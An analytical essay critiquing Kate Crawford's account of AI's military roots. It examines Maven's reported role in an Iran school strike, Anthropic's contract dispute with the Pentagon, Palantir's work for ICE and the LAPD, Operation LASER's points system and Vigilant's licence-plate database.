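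The Pentagon began an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. Most of what is publicly known about the strike comes from officials who spoke to reporters. They told Bloomberg, as Torpey recounts, that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, and they listed overreliance on Palantir's system among several preventable failures. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson answered that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. Dataconomy repeats an earlier remark by the Palantir executive Louis Mosley, who told the BBC "That's not our role" when asked about responsibility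 for military operations.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Next Web reported his remarks.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from old information. That is compatible with the investigators' reported finding that staff trusted Maven to make a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility. People can be at fault for relying too much on a machine, and the machine's design can encourage that reliance.

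Baker thinks the attention paid to Claude after the strike hid this. Reporters and members of Congress wanted to know whether a chatbot had chosen the school, which made the deaths sound like a technical error that a better model would avoid. He would rather ask who decided to shorten the military's process for choosing and checking targets. He thinks the meetings and slow reviews that Palantir's software removes also gave people a chance to notice that a file was wrong. He cites a study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians on shifts led by British officers, who worked more slowly and under tighter rules.

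Another of his examples, however, is a mistake made without Maven, even though many people were involved. In 1999 the CIA tried to locate a Yugoslav government office from three outdated maps, and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy instead. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database did not include the new address, and each reviewer relied on the previous reviewer's work.

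Baker's figures on speed also do not show how long anyone spent checking targets in Iran. The Army's stated goal in 2024 of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each of 20 people, was for exercises. Officers may have prepared many of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran in advance. According to a former senior defence official quoted by Baker, the Minab building had been on a target list for years. The military had ample time to check it and did not, though a slower final review might still have caught the mistake.

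### The case for speed

Supporters of Maven point first to the analysts' workload. Cukor has said that before such systems, staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. When most footage goes unwatched, even a mediocre detector may find something useful. During one American raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Supporters add that software does not get tired, that it might prevent attacks on friendly troops, and that a person still approves each target.

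That approval guards against mistakes only as far as the person can check the target. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'" The person approving also sees mostly what the system shows. If the database lists a school as a barracks, an officer can follow every step correctly and still approve a strike on the school.

Greater speed can also increase the number of mistakes by allowing more strikes, even when each decision gets better. If 1 per cent of strikes hit the wrong place, 100 strikes will produce one such error and 1,000 will produce ten. The error rate would have to fall to 0.1 per cent to keep the number at one. If greater speed only brings forward strikes that would have happened anyway, the number of errors need not rise.

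CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives figures only for speed. Error figures may not exist. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a military spokesperson as saying that the armed forces have "no way of knowing" whether they used AI in particular airstrikes. Without that record, nobody can compare strikes made with and without AI, so the promise of greater accuracy remains untested.

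### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon had accepted the company's terms, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When they renegotiated their contract in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to remove those limits and permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which obliged military contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

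Anthropic's objection to certain uses, however well the software performed them, revived part of the debate that Crawford thought questions about accuracy had displaced. But its position was much narrower than that of Google's employees, who wanted no part in war. Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and its limits allowed Claude to assist with targeting as long as the weapons were not fully autonomous. Google was among the companies that agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, along with OpenAI and SpaceX.

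The courts have disagreed about the government's response. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge permanently blocked a supply-chain designation, finding it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under another law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld that one, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

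In court, the government argued in effect that the Pentagon had come to rely on software that a private company could change, which is close to Crawford's claim about dependence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to another model, because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. Baker plays this down, writing that OpenAI had a replacement contract within hours and that swapping models is often a simple change of settings. Michael's account is more convincing, because signing a contract is quicker than getting a model to work on a classified network.

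But the ruling also counts against Crawford's argument. Although the government could not make Anthropic accept its terms, it could shut the company out of military work, and it found three other companies willing to replace it. The state therefore has considerable power over its suppliers, even if replacing one is slow and expensive.

Palantir would be harder to replace. It built the platform that the Pentagon plugs Claude or any successor into, and CSIS estimates that about 80,000 people now use it. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the Maven Smart System become a permanent programme with its own budget line. The Pentagon has not tried to overrule Palantir as it did Anthropic, so nobody knows how easily it could do so.

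## Palantir and Vigilant in policing and immigration enforcement

Palantir is Crawford's main example of intelligence tools spreading into civilian government. Peter Thiel, who had made his fortune at PayPal, founded the company in 2004 with Alex Karp and others, and named it after the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital firm, invested in it. Its first clients were the Defense Department, the NSA, the FBI and the CIA, and hedge funds, banks and Walmart came later. It had customers outside the armed forces long before its platform became the centre of Maven.

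Large organisations tend to keep their records in separate, incompatible databases. Palantir's engineers connect them, so a user can look up one person and see what every database holds on them. In a company, that might include emails, call logs, plane tickets and the times staff enter and leave the building. The engineers then search for patterns, such as signs that a disgruntled employee may leak documents.

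On page 194 Crawford writes that Palantir used "the same approaches seen in the Snowden documents", including infiltrating networks. But by her own description, Palantir's clients hand over whatever they are "prepared to share", whereas the NSA's FOXACID programme broke into people's computers without their knowledge. Palantir does resemble the NSA in collecting a great deal of data and looking for anomalies. Payment companies do this too, and Palantir's founders drew on PayPal's methods for catching fraud.

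Palantir's leaders readily describe AI as a military technology. Crawford quotes an opinion piece in which Thiel stresses its value to any army and grants only in passing that it has civilian uses. Karp, the chief executive, has called technology companies that refuse military work "borderline craven". In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley grew out of a partnership with the armed forces, turned to consumer apps, and should return to national defence. Karp therefore accepts much of Crawford's history but welcomes the military ties she deplores. His agreement is weak evidence for that history, because a company that sells to armies benefits from presenting defence work as the industry's true purpose. An argument for defending a country against its enemies also does not by itself justify using the same software to deport people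 who live there.

### What Palantir does for ICE

Crawford describes FALCON, a Palantir phone app that drew on police and public databases for people's immigration histories, family relationships, jobs and schools. In 2018 ICE agents used it to guide raids on almost a hundred 7-Eleven shops. She also cites a Palantir patent for an app that would photograph people during brief encounters, whether or not they were suspects, and search for their faces in all available databases. She writes about this app as a working system (p. 195). But companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is better evidence that Palantir wanted to build the app than that ICE agents used it.

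Palantir's relationship with ICE has grown since the book appeared. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker campaign group, counts more than $287 million in ICE contracts since 2011 (AFSC, 2026). The main product is a case-management system that lets agents search people's immigration and employment records, biometric data, locations, financial activity and licence plates, along with social media profiles and family ties bought from data brokers. Palantir has done this work under presidents of both parties (Axios, *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens*, 2025).

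In April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a $30 million contract for a new platform, ImmigrationOS. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists its three functions: finding and arresting the people ICE most wants to remove, tracking people who leave on their own, and making deportation logistics more efficient. Jamison (2025) reports a further $29.9 million order that October to continue the work. In February 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, signed a purchase agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion.

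OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* reproduces the contract notice, in which the first function is called "Targeting and Enforcement Prioritization". Crawford says civilian agencies took this vocabulary from the military. But ICE's highest priorities include violent criminals, gang members and visitors who have overstayed their visas, and these categories come from criminal and immigration law. The notice is evidence of a shared word, but weak evidence that ICE also adopted the Pentagon's way of sorting people.

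Palantir's tools now use data well beyond police files. Fortune (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that ICE uses a Palantir tool called ELITE, which takes in records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and from other government databases. It produces dossiers and "leads" on people ICE thinks it may be able to deport. Palantir has also begun work for the agency that handles visa and citizenship applications. *New contract shows Palantir is working on a tech platform* (Mathews, 2025) reports that this agency had referred dozens of people to ICE since September 2025.

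### Sarah Brayne among the Los Angeles police

The best evidence about Palantir in policing comes from *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017). Brayne, a sociologist, watched officers use the software during two and a half years of fieldwork with the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). She interviewed 75 people, 31 of them more than once, rode along in patrol cars and a helicopter, and sat with analysts at their desks. Because some divisions adopted the software later than others, she could observe the same kind of work with and without it.

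Brayne concluded that police work was moving towards intelligence work. Police usually become involved after a crime, and in principle they need probable cause before they search someone. Intelligence officers gather information first and then look through it for people who seem suspicious. She found five changes and ranked them by how much they altered police work. Scoring individuals and forecasting where crimes would happen altered it least, and she called both "quantified recapitulations" of older practice. Automatic alerts about a person or a car came in the middle. The two deepest changes were that police databases now covered people who had never had contact with the police and included data from institutions that had nothing to do with crime.

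Palantir's platform let an officer click on a suspect and see the phones, cars, relatives, lovers and workmates linked to that person, then ask for an alert the next time any of them came into contact with the police. Staff were working on adding hospital cameras and the names and addresses of people who had phoned Pizza Hut. Searches also became data. One detective liked to see how often other officers had looked up a name, explaining that "just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught."

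This kind of merging can also harm people the police never visit. In earlier research, Brayne found that people who had been stopped by police, arrested or imprisoned tended to avoid hospitals, banks and other institutions that keep formal records. If immigrants learn that ICE can see Medicaid data, some may stay away from the doctor.

### How the points added up

Crawford reports Brayne's view that some of these tools only amplify what police already did. Yet Crawford spends most of her discussion on a points system, which belongs to the part of police work that Brayne thought had changed least.

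Officers in one high-crime division used the system to rank "chronic offenders". They gave a person 5 points for each of four things: a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. They added 1 point for every police contact:

score = 5 × (criteria met) + (police contacts).

A man on probation whom the police list as a gang member starts with 10 points. An officer told Brayne that such a person might get stopped one day for jaywalking and the next for failing to signal, and "that's two points", which brings him to 12. Officers watched people with high scores more closely, so each stop made another stop, and another point, more likely. After six stops he has 16 points, even if he has done nothing worse than jaywalk in the meantime. He then ranks above a man on probation with a violent record and a handgun arrest, who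 has 15 points if police haven't stopped him.

Crawford calls this "Palantir's point system" (p. 198) and then refers to "the machine learning approaches of Palantir and its ilk". Both descriptions are wrong. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) explains that the department designed the programme, Operation LASER, with a research firm called Justice & Security Strategies, on a grant from the US Justice Department. Officers used Palantir to check people's records and to produce bulletins about them. The score involved no machine learning and could be calculated by hand.

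The inspector general's findings also suggest that the feedback loop was weaker in practice than on paper. Officers were supposed to count only "quality" contacts. Staff said these were encounters connected with a gun, but no document defined the term, so a jaywalking stop might or might not have counted. Most people on the list had fewer than five such contacts, although a few had between 20 and 45. When officers went to check on someone's parole or make contact, they did not find the person about 70 per cent of the time. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points, apparently because some stations had picked people whom detectives or patrol officers recommended.

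The loop may well have affected the few people with dozens of contacts, but it does not describe the typical case. Even this is uncertain, because for about half of the recorded actions the inspector general could not tell whether the programme had prompted them. The ethnic make-up of the active list, 53 per cent Latino and 31 per cent Black, was close to that of people arrested for violent crime. That similarity does not rule out bias in the programme, since arrests also depend on where the police choose to look.

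The LAPD suspended the points system in August 2018 and ended Operation LASER the following spring. Crawford's book, published two years later, still describes the system in the present tense.

### Vigilant's licence plates

Vigilant Solutions, founded in 2005, put cameras on cars, lamp posts, car parks and apartment buildings to photograph every passing licence plate, and sold access to the resulting database to police, private investigators, banks and insurers. A bank could use it to find a car it wanted to repossess. Some local governments also gave Vigilant their lists of unpaid court fees. When a camera photographed a listed plate, officers pulled the driver over and offered a choice: pay on the spot, with a 25 per cent surcharge for Vigilant, or be arrested.

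ICE's contract with Vigilant gave it access to five billion license plate records from private businesses and 1.5 billion data points from eighty local police agencies. ICE's own privacy policy limits what it may collect near schools, churches and protests, but ICE did not collect this data itself. It paid to search Vigilant's database, which, Crawford writes, had far fewer restrictions (p. 200).

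Brayne heard much the same from police in Los Angeles, who sometimes found it simpler to buy private data because fewer legal checks applied. She also describes a murder case that shows why they want the data. Plate readers near the remote spot where someone had dumped the body had recorded three cars at about the right time, one from Utah, one from New Mexico and one from Compton, in Los Angeles County. Detectives traced the Compton car to a member of a gang at war with the victim's, which gave them grounds for a search warrant. Police could use the database to solve the case only because it already held records of everyone else who had driven past.

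Flock Safety has since built another national network of plate cameras. Its customers are mostly police departments, towns and residents' associations, and they can let police elsewhere search their camera data. In 2025 404 Media reported that local officers had run searches on behalf of immigration agents, although ICE had no contract with Flock. Later that year Flock paused pilot projects with Department of Homeland Security agencies. Crawford had warned that ICE was getting plate data through informal arrangements with local police, and a shared network makes such arrangements easier.

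### Who answers for the software

People harmed by these systems may struggle to hold anyone responsible. The US Constitution restrains the government but mostly does not restrain private companies, and governments tend to deny responsibility for errors in systems they bought, saying they do not understand them. Crawford and the legal scholar Jason Schultz propose that courts should, in certain contexts, treat a company as a state actor if its AI system directly influences government decisions. People could then sue the company for violating their constitutional rights, as they can sue a state, and the company would have more reason to look for errors before selling its product.

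Michigan officials have acknowledged that the state's MiDAS system made at least 20,000 false accusations of benefit fraud, about half of Crawford's figure, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of an Associated Press story. Five residents sued officials and contractors in 2017. In *Cahoo v. Sas Inst. Inc*, the judge, Lawson (2018), wrote that by most accounts the system lacked human oversight, found fraud where none existed and gave the accused little or no notice. He later allowed the residents' claim of losing property without due process to proceed against two companies, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he found enough evidence that FAST had contributed to the alleged violation, and said that without CSG's work the agency "would have been unable to develop MiDAS".

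Due process is a right against the state, so this claim could succeed against the companies only if their work counted as the state's. Courts can therefore already do some of what Crawford and Schultz want. But the judge decided only that the case could proceed and did not find the companies liable. Such litigation is also slow. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit was still deciding appeals in the case six years after it began (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

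Palantir usually replies to critics that its clients own and control the data and decide what to do with it. This was largely true in Los Angeles, where the police department designed the score and its officers chose whom to visit. The reply is less convincing for a tool like ELITE, because whoever builds software that produces leads has some influence over what counts as a lead. Vigilant could not use this defence, because it gathered and sold much of the data itself. Yet treating Vigilant as a state actor might change little, because the Constitution would then restrict the company only as it restricts the police, and the LAPD already photographs passing plates without a warrant.

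### Military software and older police habits

Brayne saw one way military tools reach the police. At surveillance-industry conferences, sales staff often demonstrated a product in another setting, usually a military one, and asked officers whether they would like something similar. This happened more often than what she had expected, which was that officers would describe their problems and ask what the software could do. Palantir's platform spread from the intelligence agencies to southern California's fusion centre in 2009. The centre was one of 78 offices that the federal government funded after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that agencies could share information. The LAPD began using the platform in 2011. Its spread from intelligence agencies to a city's police within a few years, through the same company, is good support for Crawford's claim about the spread of tools.

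The evidence is weaker for Crawford's claim that military ideas came with the tools. The sociologist Ernest Burgess was calculating which parolees would reoffend in 1928, and New York's police began managing by crime statistics in 1994. Brayne thinks policing began to shift towards intelligence work before big data, partly because the Supreme Court had made it easier to stop people on weak grounds, a point Crawford concedes in an endnote. Even Operation LASER's militaristic talk of "extracting" offenders came from a medical analogy, in which its designers compared the programme to a surgeon removing tumours.

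MiDAS also had domestic origins. University of Michigan STPP (2024) reports that Michigan's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, the year before Governor Snyder took office. Around that time, the state's auditor found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. A second Michigan system cut off food assistance to people with outstanding felony warrants, and wrongly matched more than 19,000 residents to warrants between 2012 and 2015. That system used police records to administer welfare, with no sign of a military source.

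But police habits have some military origins, which predate the term "artificial intelligence" by decades. According to the LSE Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020), the LAPD's first ventures into information technology followed the example of August Vollmer, a police chief who had learned surveillance as an American officer in the Philippines.

The longer history that the HASTAC reviewer wanted goes back at least to eighteenth-century New York, where laws required enslaved people to carry a light after dark unless a white person was with them. Simone Browne describes these laws in *Dark Matters* (2015). She uses the term "racializing surveillance" for ways of watching people that sort them by race, and argues that they change with time and place. Unlike Palantir's origins, a history like this explains why the police were already stopping some people far more often than others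 when the software arrived.

On this evidence, the software Los Angeles bought came from the intelligence world, while ranking people and repeatedly stopping the same ones was the police's own habit. The LAPD dropped its points system, but officers had long ranked people in their heads. The joined databases, which Brayne considered the real change, did not depend on the points system.
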